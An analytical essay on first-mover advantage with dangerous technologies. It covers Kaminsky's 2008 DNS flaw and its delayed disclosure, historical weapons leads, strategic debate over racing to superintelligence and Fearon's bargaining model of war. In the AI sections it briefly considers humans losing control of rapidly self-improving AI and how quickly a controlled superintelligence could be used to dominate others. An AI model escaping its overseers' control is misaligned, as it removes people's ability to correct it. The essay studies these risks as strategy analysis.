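# First-mover advantage in dangerous technology and the case for delaying publication

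## What does it mean to be first with a dangerous technology?

First-mover advantage is what a party gains by having a capability before others do. When the capability is dangerous (a bomb, an engineered pathogen, a way of breaking into computers), the advantage can include the power to coerce, disarm or spy on others until they copy the capability or learn to defend against it. Whoever makes such a discovery also has to decide whether and when to publish it.

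Early in 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky was looking for a faster way to stream video when he found a way to break the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory, which turns a website's name into the numerical address of the machine that hosts it. An attacker using his method could send people who typed their bank's address to a fake site, or intercept their email. MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) describes what he did next. He phoned Paul Vixie, who ran the organisation behind the most common DNS software, and in March the two of them brought engineers from Microsoft, Cisco and other companies, and people from the US government, to a secret meeting at Microsoft's campus. Attackers often work out a flaw by studying its fix, so the group agreed that every company would release its fix on the same day, 8 July. Kaminsky then told the public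 that a serious flaw existed, asked other researchers not to speculate about it for 30 days, and promised to explain it fully at a conference on 6 August.

### From markets to weapons

The standard analysis of first-mover advantage comes from business economics. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, reviewed the theory and evidence on pioneering firms and named three main sources of advantage. Technological leadership comes from experience, which lowers a firm's costs, and from winning races for patents or research results. Pre-emption means taking scarce assets, such as raw materials, before rivals can. Switching costs are the money or effort it takes buyers to leave the first brand for a later one. Latecomers also have advantages, because they can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, wait for others to resolve the uncertainty, enter through a newer technology,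 and profit from the pioneer's slowness to change.

Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *first mover advantage* adds network effects, which arise when customers want a common standard or want to deal with one another. It also cautions that first movers often do worse than the firms that follow them, and that grabbing resources early seldom gives a large advantage in practice.

Technological leadership is the first-mover advantage that carries over best to weapons, though it has to be protected differently. A firm can publish its method in a patent and rely on the courts to stop imitators, but no court will stop a rival state, so the holder of a weapon has to rely on secrecy and on staying ahead. Secrecy may be hard to keep. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that at current levels of cybersecurity, nobody can prevent states from stealing advanced AI models.

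Pre-emption applies only partly to weapons. Govind Pimpale's essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* points out that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, while cyberweapons need only a computer. A state might corner the supply of uranium or plutonium, but cyberweapons have no comparable scarce input. However, the holder of a weapon can use or threaten to use it to stop rivals from building their own, an option no lawful firm has.

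Switching costs and network effects hardly apply to weapons, because they work on customers, and the target of a weapon isn't choosing a supplier. Perhaps the nearest military equivalent is an ally that has built its forces around the leader's equipment, but that gives the leader influence over a friend, not an enemy. The latecomer's advantages, however, still apply almost fully. A country that tests a new bomb pays for the experiment, and every other country learns for free that the bomb works.

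Being first may be worth a great deal or very little. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) mathematically models states competing to build artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It represents the winner's advantage as a number W between 0, where winning brings no advantage over the loser, and 1, where the winner takes all. W depends on, among other things, how hostile the parties are and how fast winning turns into military power.

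### Having, striking and knowing

People often run together having a weapon first, striking first, and knowing first that a weapon is possible.

Having a dangerous technology first means possessing it before others do. In the late 1940s, the United States had practical atomic bombs and the means to deliver them, and the Soviet Union did not.

First-strike advantage is the gain from attacking first when both sides are armed. A counterforce strike targets the enemy's forces, and a decapitation strike targets its leaders. If either would leave the victim unable to retaliate, the side that shoots first wins, so both sides have a reason to hurry. If the victim could still inflict unacceptable damage in return, shooting first gains nothing. Strategists call this condition mutually assured destruction. A state can have a first-strike advantage without a first-mover advantage, or the reverse. For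 example, two countries that have both had missiles for decades have no first-mover advantage over each other, but each may gain by striking first if the other's missiles are exposed.

Knowing how a dangerous technology could work is different from having it. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, about thirty years before anyone built one. He knew from contemporary physics that radium held enormous energy, and he reasoned that releasing it much faster would make a terrible weapon. The idea gave him no leverage over anybody, because building a bomb would take an industry's worth of work. Kaminsky, by contrast, wrote "a little code" to check his suspicion, and that code was already a working attack. The work needed to turn knowledge into a usable technology varies enormously from one technology to another, and it determines how much anyone can achieve by withholding the knowledge.

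### How large the lead is, and which side it favours

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the largest possible lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for its holder to achieve complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that what is sufficient depends on the holder's situation, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

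People don't seem to agree on a historical example of first-mover advantage. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, one reader proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men with superior technology twice brought down empires of millions. Others answered that disease was a major cause of the empires' fall and that many local rebels joined the Spanish. The same reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world had it attacked Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and doubted that losing a few more cities would have defeated it.

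These are forum comments, and nobody can rerun the history. Still, Lieberman raises the same objection about pioneering firms that applies to the Spanish example, which is that they may succeed because of skills they already had and not because they moved first. The atomic example has the same weakness. The United States already had a large share of the world's economy and military power when it built the first bomb, so even if it had used the bomb to dominate the world, we could infer little about what the bomb could have done for a small group.

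Pimpale proposes a tighter definition, under which an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. Bostrom kept the will separate from the ability, and his usage seems better for judging real monopolies. Under Pimpale's definition, a state that could disarm its rivals but chooses not to would have no decisive advantage, and there would be no way to describe what it had refrained from doing.

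Present-day states would find it hard to gain a decisive advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which examines the case for racing to superintelligence, uses the narrower phrase "decisive military advantage" and argues that superintelligence would provide one only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. The next section covers when a smaller lead still gives decisive leverage.

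The value of a lead also depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack with a technology compared with defending against it. The DNS flaw is an example where this balance is unusually easy to measure. A server looking up an address tagged its query with one of about 65,000 numbers, chosen at random, and accepted the first reply with the same number. An attacker could send forged replies with guessed numbers, but had time for only a few guesses before the real reply arrived, and the server then stored that answer for up to several days. Kaminsky got around this limit by making the server look up addresses that did not exist (1.google.com, then 2.google.com, and so on). The server had no stored answers for these, so it sent a new query each time, which gave the attacker almost unlimited guesses.

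Each guess had one chance in 65,000 of being right, so tens of thousands of forgeries were usually enough, and Kaminsky's test attacks took as little as ten seconds. The repair lengthened the number an attacker had to guess, which raised the guesses needed into the billions. The attack remained possible in principle, but at the rate those tests imply, it would take days at least.

For most weapons, no one can quantify the balance between attack and defence, and experts disagree even about which side it favours. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that AI will favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons or find an enemy's missile submarines. An impenetrable missile defence could also help an attacker, since a state behind it could strike without fearing retaliation. The political scientist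 James Fearon doubts all this and thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them.

### How information does harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) also supplied the usual vocabulary for the discoverer's side of the problem. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom classifies these hazards by what is communicated. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a data hazard because the details themselves are dangerous. The idea of using fission to make a bomb is an idea hazard because a capable reader can work out the details. Merely demonstrating that a bomb is possible may also encourage others to try. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a potent possibility that was already public, so that an adversary no longer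 has to search for it. Trying to conceal an idea can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices may conclude that the idea is valuable.

Kaminsky's announcement of 8 July gave no details, but it showed other security researchers where to look. One of them, Halvar Flake, thought that silence did more harm than speculation. He read some introductory material, including the German Wikipedia article on DNS, and published a guess about the flaw. In the discussion that followed, a full explanation appeared on a security firm's website. The firm quickly took it down, but copies had already spread.

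### What a discoverer can hold back, and how

The DNS secret came out in three parts, and the gaps between them show why it matters which part a discoverer withholds. On 8 July the public learned that an attack existed. According to CircleID, a site that covers internet infrastructure, the method leaked on 21 July and working attack code was published on 23 July. By 28 July there were reports of possible first attacks. The method was meant to stay secret for a month, but it leaked after 13 days, and turning it into a working tool took about two more days.

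Announcing the flaw without explaining it also caused problems for defenders. The patch disrupted some corporate firewalls, and many administrators complained that they could not weigh that trouble against a danger nobody would describe. Several respected researchers suspected a publicity stunt until Kaminsky explained the flaw to two of them on a private call. Even so, the delay gave defenders time to act. When Kaminsky described the flaw publicly on 6 August, 70 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had installed the patch, according to MIT Technology Review, although 30 to 40 per cent of the internet's name servers were still open to attack.

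Discoverers can withhold their work in several ways. Permanent secrecy means never intending to release the result. Delayed publication means withholding a result, method or tool with the intention of releasing it later. In a staged release, selected users get access first and wider groups later, as when an AI developer lets security firms use a new model before the public can. Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, usually with a deadline. Kaminsky combined two of these forms, using coordinated disclosure at his March meeting and delayed publication when he stayed silent between 8 July and 6 August.

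The same combination occurred in 2026 on a far larger scale. Anthropic, an AI company, announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, software flaws unknown to those who could fix them, in every major operating system and web browser, among other software. It withheld most of the details because, according to its technical post, over 99 per cent of the flaws had not yet been fixed. Unlike Kaminsky, Anthropic also had a tool for finding more flaws, and anyone with access to the model can use it whether or not a description of any particular flaw is ever published.

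Delaying publication protects people while they are still exposed by keeping a dangerous capability in few hands, but those few people still have it. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, which a state can reveal and still use to threaten, from covert ones, which stop working once the other side knows about them. An unrepaired software flaw is almost entirely covert, because its holder loses the advantage when the details come out and defenders act on them. From the March meeting until 8 July 2008, a small group that included people from one government knew how to redirect much of the world's internet traffic, and nobody outside the group could defend against it. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of them misused the knowledge. But everyone else was unknowingly relying on their restraint, and every week of delay that kept the flaw from criminals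 also prolonged the group's advantage.

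## When does being first give decisive leverage, and for how long?

A lead probably gives decisive leverage only if four conditions hold. The capability must defeat rivals' existing defences and remove the victim's power to retaliate. The holder must deploy enough of it before anyone else copies it, and must be able to lock in the gain so that it outlasts the lead.

### The four conditions

Many weapons have beaten existing defences without deciding much. The American strategist Bernard Brodie gives two examples in *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons*, written in the early 1950s. Germany used both in the First World War, which it lost. In 1914 the Germans achieved complete surprise with 11-inch and 16.5-inch howitzers, which reduced the Belgian fortresses. Chlorine gas, released from ordinary industrial containers, was extremely effective the first time an army used it,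 but defenders soon found easy ways to cope with it.

Deploying a weapon at scale can take much longer than getting one to work. According to Brodie, the two atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Japan were the only two it had, and only one more was nearly ready. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* discusses the same issue for AI as "breakout time", which is how long someone would need to control a superintelligence before they could use it to dominate everyone else. A rogue employee might need only a few hours, while a military coup might need days. Software can be copied quickly onto more machines, but if the plan depends on AI-designed drones or missiles, someone still has to manufacture them.

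Avoiding effective retaliation is the hardest condition to meet against a nuclear power. Pimpale describes several ways mutually assured destruction could fail. The victim's leaders might be dead or unwilling to order a second strike. The attacker might have destroyed all the victim's missiles and submarines. Or the second strike might not matter enough to the attacker, who has shelters or missile defences, or is a dictator who doesn't care how many of his people die. An advantage that causes none of these failures can't be decisive, because the victim can deter its use.

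Disarming a nuclear power requires near perfection. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 12 missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance of sinking all 12 is 0.95¹², or about 54 per cent. If the chance per submarine rises to 99 per cent, the chance of sinking all 12 rises to about 89 per cent, which still leaves roughly one chance in nine that at least one submarine survives and can retaliate against the attacker's cities. Decisive leverage is much easier to achieve against a country with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally.

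The most ambitious way to lock in the gain is what Bostrom called a singleton, a permanent world government with a single decision-making agency. It could arise without war. Pimpale suggests that an enforceable treaty creating one international AI project, with strong punishments for countries that defect, would give the project's leadership a decisive advantage. But winning a war may not be enough to lock in a gain. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger points out that the United States did not lack military capacity in Afghanistan and Iraq but still couldn't impose the governments it wanted. He also doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would win everyday international disputes, since nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons.

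### How long the window stays open

Even a holder who could meet all of these conditions needs enough time to do it. A simple formula shows how the times fit together:

usable window = the shorter of (time until a rival copies, time until a countermeasure works) − time to deploy

We count all times from when the holder gets the capability and assume, for now, that rivals learn of it then too. The numbers below are made up for illustration and don't describe any real weapon.

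Suppose a rival needs 48 months to copy the weapon and 30 months to build a working countermeasure, while the holder needs 12 months to deploy. The countermeasure arrives before the copy, so the usable window is 30 − 12 = 18 months. If the holder needs 24 months to lock in its gain, perhaps by disarming its rivals and setting up inspections to keep them from rearming, the lead isn't decisive, even though the holder has the weapon to itself for four years.

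Changing one number at a time shows which delays matter:

| Case | Copy (months) | Countermeasure (months) | Deployment (months) | Usable window (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 48 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Rival needs twice as long to copy | 96 | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| Holder deploys twice as fast | 48 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Spies cut copying to 20 months | 20 | 30 | 12 | 8 |

Making the weapon harder to copy doesn't lengthen the holder's window in this case, because the countermeasure still closes it at the same time. Deploying faster adds six months, which is just enough. If spies help the rival copy the weapon in 20 months, the copy arrives before the countermeasure and the window shrinks to 8 months.

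The formula is crude because it assumes the window closes on a particular day and ignores retaliation. In practice, the window closes gradually, since the first countermeasures usually work badly and the first copies are few. If the victim can still destroy the holder's cities, the window is probably useless for conquest, however long it lasts, though it may be long enough for spying or winning a smaller dispute.

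### Threatening with a secret weapon

A weapon's holder can coerce an opponent only if the opponent knows about the weapon, but an opponent who knows can start copying it and preparing a defence.

Brodie thought the most important secret about many weapons is that they exist. The bombing of Hiroshima gave that secret away. It made the Soviet Union very eager to copy the bomb, showed how much importance the Americans attached to strategic bombing, and ensured that the bomb could never again come as a complete surprise. After that, secrecy could do little except delay the first Soviet bomb and keep it less efficient than the American ones, but Brodie thought this was still worth doing. Many nuclear scientists said there was no secret about the bomb, since the Soviets would build one sooner or later. He answered that the difference between sooner and later could matter a great deal politically.

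In his account, whether a state should show a weapon depends on how easily others can counter it. Some weapons are simple tricks, like chlorine gas, that an enemy can cope with soon after seeing them. A state should almost never reveal these to make an impression, since they don't look impressive and revealing them destroys their value. Others, like a long-range bomber or the atomic bomb, take years of science and engineering. A rival who knows that such a weapon exists still has to work out how to build it, so the holder loses much less by showing it.

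He allowed two exceptions for the simple tricks. A state that expects an attack might reveal a gadget to make the attacker lose confidence and postpone the attack. An aggressor might reveal one to force an immediate concession before the victim has time to respond. His example was a state suddenly announcing that merchant ships in all of its opponent's harbours carry its atomic bombs. But he knew of few historical cases, and he doubted that the British had even considered revealing their search radar to weaken German confidence before the Battle of Britain.

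Most software flaws are simple tricks, which makes them poor tools for coercion but doesn't make them safe. Pimpale argues that capabilities that depend on secrecy tend to cause more harm than ones a state can reveal, because the holder can gain from them only by using them, not by threatening to.

The best time to reveal a weapon is after deploying it. Brodie observed that a demonstration impresses people more, and requires less sacrifice from the holder, when the weapon exists in substantial numbers and not just as a prototype. Waiting also lengthens the usable window. In the starting case, rivals learned of the weapon at once and the window was 18 months. If the holder instead keeps the weapon secret until it finishes deploying in month 12, the rivals start their 30 months of work on a countermeasure only then. The usable window is then 30 months, more than the 24 the holder needs. The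 secret has to last at least six months for the plan to work. If it leaks in month 4, for example, the window is only 4 + 30 − 12 = 22 months.

Keeping a weapon secret while building it in quantity is difficult, though states have sometimes managed it. By the time an aircraft is in mass production, many people have trained on it and crowds have watched it fly. But Japan began work in 1922 on a torpedo that burned pure oxygen, which gave it more speed or range, and the United States didn't find out until well into the Pacific War. The Americans also hid the proximity fuze, which made an anti-aircraft shell explode when it came near its target, for over a year after large parts of their fleet had begun using it. They did this partly by firing it only at sea for almost two years, because the enemy couldn't recover dud shells there. They didn't use it in land artillery until the Battle of the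 Bulge in December 1944. The secrecy worked, but it left American soldiers without a weapon that would have helped them.

Secrecy can also mislead the country that keeps the secret. Britain's underwater detector, Asdic, was so secret that nobody could openly discuss its limitations, and Brodie thought this encouraged the British to build too few destroyers and convoy escorts.

### How long weapons leads have lasted

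For most of the nineteenth century, governments hardly tried to keep new weapons secret. Engineering magazines printed detailed drawings of guns and warships, and arms manufacturers sold to anyone. When the German firm Krupp developed a much better armour plate in 1895, every navy in the world was putting it on new ships within three years, according to Brodie. The American navy bought it from two American steel companies that had licensed the process. But openness didn't guarantee a short lead. By 1851 the Prussian army had adopted the needle-gun, a rifle that soldiers could load quickly while lying down, and in 1864 it used the rifle while fighting alongside Austria against Denmark. The Austrians could easily have adopted it but didn't, and in 1866 it helped the Prussians defeat them at Sadowa.

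The British broke with this openness when they built HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship with far more heavy guns than earlier ones. That case and the two great nuclear cases give a rough idea of how long a lead lasts when the holder is trying to protect it:

| Weapon | Holder's first | Rival's first | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | about 34 months |
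| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | about 49 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | about 37 months |

The battleship dates mark when the ships entered service and the bomb dates mark the first tests, so a lead in bombs includes the time it takes to turn a test device into a weapon.

The *Dreadnought* gave Britain less of an advantage than its 34-month lead suggests. The next battleships of the same type didn't join the fleet until 1909, so Britain had only one for most of that time. Spies can't have mattered very much, because the central idea was obvious to anyone who looked at the ship, and the United States had already designed similar ones. Secrecy seems to have made little difference, since Krupp's armour, which Krupp was selling, spread about as quickly. Critics in Parliament and the press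 also pointed out at the time that secrecy would encourage other countries to be secretive too, to the disadvantage of a peace-seeking nation like Britain.

Being first may even hurt a country that is already ahead. Brodie quotes a British admiral who called the prime minister a fool in 1805 for encouraging experiments with submarines. The admiral reasoned that Britain commanded the seas, so it didn't want a new way of fighting that could take that command away.

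Espionage mattered much more for the fission bomb. Two spies independently gave the Soviet Union the American design for a plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core until a chain reaction starts. Because the two accounts agreed, Soviet scientists could be fairly confident that the design wasn't American disinformation, and they copied it for their first bomb. The design also made it easier to build a bomb from the poorer uranium ore that was left after the United States and Britain had tried to corner the world's supply of high-quality ore. The Soviets could still use the poorer ore to make plutonium, while separating the uranium for a simpler bomb would have been slower and more expensive.

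Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved the Soviet Union. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated two to three years, which implies that the American lead would have lasted six or seven years without them. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), thinks it's an open question whether they saved any time, given how laboriously Soviet scientists checked everything they received, though he accepts that the spies at least removed a lot of uncertainty. Holloway's figure is only a judgement, but it seems more likely than not that the spies saved some time, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. The Americans also published a good deal themselves. They released an official history, the Smyth Report, less than a week after the bombing of Hiroshima, and Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of the problems they had to solve.

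The length of the American lead in hydrogen bombs depends on what counts as having the weapon. The device that the United States tested in November 1952 was the size of a building, and no aircraft could have carried it. Nine months later, in August 1953, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion, though its design was different and more limited. The Soviet Union first tested a two-stage bomb, the kind that can be made almost arbitrarily powerful, in November 1955. The United States had first tested a compact two-stage bomb in March 1954, so its lead in practical weapons was about 20 months. The spy Klaus Fuchs had given the Soviet Union early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but the British arrested him in early 1950, before American scientists found the design that worked.

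Three cases are too few to support a general rule, and in all of them the rival was a great power with a strong scientific and industrial base. A weaker rival would presumably have taken much longer. The rival's first test may also be the wrong endpoint for measuring the leader's advantage. The Soviet test of 1949 ended the American monopoly, but the Soviet Union had few means of delivering a bomb to the United States for some years after that, so the American advantage outlasted the monopoly.

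### Whether advanced AI would be different

Most people who expect a decisive advantage in the near future expect it to come from AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman give two conditions for the first state with superintelligence to gain one. The AI would have to undermine nuclear deterrence, and it would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability. If the improvement were gradual, other states could start their own projects and roughly keep up, or could interfere with the leader's project before it gave the leader a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions, without claiming that either will hold, because the people who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume them. They argue that the race would be a mistake even under those assumptions.

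They also distinguish superintelligence from AI that merely matches people in every area. A country might benefit from human-level AI mainly by spreading it through its economy, as happened with the technologies of the Industrial Revolution, and it could do so without being the first to invent it.

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, questions whether any single advance in AI would be decisive. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to think that at some level N, the holder can dominate anyone at level N − 1. But perhaps no single step is decisive, and a holder at level 30 can dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, being first matters much less than being far ahead. Pimpale reaches a similar view because he thinks AI built the way it is today would take months or years to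 become strongly superintelligent, rather than the hours or weeks earlier theorists imagined. Several projects could be advancing at once during that time.

Getting far ahead may be difficult. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report the argument that each further improvement takes more data and computing power than the last, so it is harder for the leader to advance than for its followers to catch up. Followers can also train their own models on the answers of the leader's model, a technique called distillation, or steal the model itself. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where the top level means being able to hold off a well-resourced state that has made the theft a top priority. No quick fix would get them to level 4 or 5 within a few months.

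The main reply is that AI might start improving AI. If each model finds more efficient ways to train the next one, and these gains don't quickly run out, a small lead could become a large one before followers react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such a fast process would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case nobody would hold a decisive advantage. This seems to be a good reason not to race, but a weaker reason to doubt that a decisive advantage will happen, because people could still have a good chance of keeping control even if the risk of losing it rises. They acknowledge that none of their considerations is conclusive. For example, AI might improve security enough to prevent model theft. A thief would also need the skill to use and improve a stolen model and, presumably, enough computing power to run it on a comparable scale.

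Weisiger expects only a modest first-mover advantage, even if a country gets human-level AI first and its AI thinks better and faster than any general. Better thinking helps less than one might expect because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, and even a perfect strategist sometimes loses to an unpredictable opponent. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 depended on a deception that could have ended with the attacking army surrounded. An AI might have picked the best gamble available, but it could still have lost.

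Countermeasures and production also limit what greater speed can achieve. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming and simple netting, and any system that gives one side a big advantage becomes the other side's main target. An army using AI would need a constant supply of new equipment, so factory output would limit what it could do. Weisiger can hardly imagine a rational government attempting a disarming strike as long as nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find.

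His argument is most convincing about physical weapons, which take time to build and which an enemy can see and shoot at. It's less convincing about computers. He fairly says that AI has no reliable way to reach systems that are physically disconnected from the internet, but the Stuxnet worm is widely believed to have reached Iran's disconnected uranium centrifuges on a USB stick. He wrote in November 2025, before Anthropic announced the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Those flaws don't refute his argument, since he already expected AI to be most useful in cyberwar, and finding flaws falls far short of leaving a country defenceless.

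The two sides are largely answering different questions. Weisiger reasons from wars between armies with broadly similar technology, where every advantage soon met a counter. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes a leap so large that counters would come too late. Examples from Ukraine can't show what would happen after such a leap, but assuming one isn't evidence that it's likely. The most important open question is probably whether AI could locate and destroy nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons at once. Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such a scheme even if a superintelligence devised it. The submarine arithmetic gives his view some support, because the defender only has to keep a few warheads safe.

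### When an economic lead feeds itself

Unlike the leads discussed so far, an economic lead might grow by itself instead of running out, which would give the holder an advantage without any surprise attack. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, published by the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models mathematically when this would happen. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a gap that keeps widening and that the follower can't close, by any policy open to it, in the time that matters.

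The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task. It tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, deployment, and hardware for running AI. The leader begins with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, which then fades. After that, the gaps affect each other. Better AI leads to wider deployment, which produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Meanwhile, the follower narrows the gaps through imitation and investment.

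When hardware is plentiful, the core of the model comes down to two equations. In simplified notation, with T for the technology gap and D for the deployment gap (both measured as logarithms of the ratio between the two economies), they are:

rate of change of T = bD − aT

rate of change of D = cT − eD

Here a and e are the speeds at which the follower catches up in technology and deployment, b is how strongly deployment improves technology, and c is how strongly better technology increases deployment. If a and e are both positive, the lead fades when a × e is greater than b × c and grows when it is smaller.

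In one of Sytsma's scenarios, AI progress stalls, with a and e at 0.25, b at 0.05 and c at 0.1. The catch-up effect, ae, is then 0.0625, which exceeds the feedback effect, bc, at 0.005, and the two economies return to parity. In another, a and e are 0.2 while b and c are both 0.9, so feedback exceeds catch-up by 0.81 to 0.04 and the gap explodes, even though the follower is catching up quite quickly in each area taken alone. A lead can also grow because a is negative, meaning that better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI, which is the intelligence explosion. When hardware is scarce, the leader can also extend its lead by reinvesting its income in more hardware.

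Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Between 20 and 24 per cent of the runs returned to parity, depending on the scenario. In 2,024 runs, about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs the model was unstable but the gap grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer.

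These proportions shouldn't be read as probabilities, because they depend heavily on the ranges from which the parameters were drawn. The most important parameter is a, the speed of catching up in technology, which Sytsma drew evenly from between −0.50 and 0.30. A negative a means an intelligence explosion, so about five in eight runs assume one from the outset. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 had a negative a. By a rough calculation from these figures, a hundredfold gap appeared in nearly 80 per cent of the runs with an intelligence explosion and about 5 per cent of those without. For someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely, the model is therefore evidence that a runaway economic lead is unlikely too.

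The value of −0.50 is partly guesswork. Sytsma began with an estimate that improvements in AI software now double effective computing power every six months, and assumed that automated research would make this four times faster. He then assumed that half of the improvement counts towards the general quality of technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader instead of spreading to the follower. Halving either fraction would halve the result. He says b and c have no empirical precedent, and he let them vary from 0 to 1.

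The length of the head start affected how extreme the outcome was but had little effect on whether the economies diverged. When investment responded quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 per cent, but the share returning to parity stayed at about 20 per cent. This is because any lead grows if the feedback is stronger than the catching up and shrinks if it is weaker. The usable window is different, because a few months there can decide the outcome.

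Sytsma acknowledges that his model assumes AI does what its owners want and leaves out alliances and wars. It also keeps catch-up speeds constant, whereas a real follower might try harder as it fell further behind, which could turn an ever-growing gap into a very large but stable one. He doesn't claim that a richer economy could coerce a poorer one. Even in the runs with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear, and a nuclear-armed follower would still have its missiles by then.

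He also simulated a follower responding, once the leader was five times richer, with a package of strong measures to restrict the leader's computing hardware and slow its research. Without an intelligence explosion, the package prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the runs that would otherwise have reached one. With an intelligence explosion, it did so in only 12 per cent. Acting earlier raised that to about 25 per cent, but the benefit fell quickly as the gap widened, so a follower who waits to be sure that the lead is growing may act too late.

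## Why does a temporary lead tempt both sides to act early?

A follower who expects the leader to pull further ahead has a reason to act soon, and so does a leader who expects the follower to catch up. This can lead to war even if neither side is greedy or mistaken.

The usual explanation comes from *Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon argues that because war is costly, there should always be some peaceful division of whatever two states are disputing that both would prefer to fighting. He then looks for reasons why rational states might still fail to agree on one.

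One reason is that states hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his forces a fifty-fifty chance if they attacked immediately. The Japanese couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because explaining how they planned to win might have ruined the plan. The holder of a secret weapon that works only once has the same problem, because revealing the weapon might make it useless.

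The other main reason is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when nobody is hiding anything. A state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later. It could demand better terms, and no court or police force would hold it to the old ones. The declining state knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage. Even if it expects no attack, it fears the terms it would have to accept in peacetime.

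Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914. German leaders ran a serious risk of war partly because Russia's army was growing, and a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans and perhaps broken up Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders much more willing to risk war. He doesn't think it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

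### A two-period example

A simplified version of Fearon's model has two periods, which count equally. In each period the two sides divide something worth 1. The leader would win a war with probability p if it fought now and q if it fought later, and a war reduces each side's payoff by c. The winner takes everything from then on.

If the leader attacks now, it can expect 2p − c. If it keeps the peace, the most the rival can offer in the first period is everything, which is worth 1. In the second period the rival will concede at most q + c, because it would rather fight than give up more. So no peaceful bargain satisfies the leader if

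2p − c > 1 + q + c

Suppose the leader would almost certainly win now, with p at 0.95, and a war costs each side 0.05. The table shows what the leader can expect in three cases:

| Case | War now | Peace, on the best terms the leader could get | Peace, if the rival sets the later terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival catches up (q = 0.5) | 1.85 | 1.55 | 1.45 |
| Rival gains only a little (q = 0.85) | 1.85 | 1.90 | 1.80 |
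| Rival catches up, but war costs the leader 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.55 | 1.00 |

In the first case, the leader does better by going to war, whatever the rival offers. In the second, the rival gains too little for war to be worth it, as long as the leader gets good terms later. In the third, the rival can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and a peaceful bargain again exists.

In the last column, attacking now is the leader's better option in all three cases. This column follows Fearon's own assumption that the rising state sets the terms once it is strong, leaving the leader with only what it could expect from fighting then. The more a war would hurt the leader, the less attractive attacking now becomes, but the leader's position in later bargaining also weakens, because the rival knows how much the leader wants to avoid a fight.

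Fearon's full model shows the same effect. It runs for infinitely many periods, each worth δ times the one before. If the rising state's chance of winning goes from p₁ to p₂, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². When states care a lot about the future, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is tiny, so a moderate cost hardly deters anyone, though an enormous one still does. In the two-period example, war is no longer worthwhile for the leader once it costs more than 0.9, because the rival can always offer a first period worth 1. A nuclear war would presumably cost far more.

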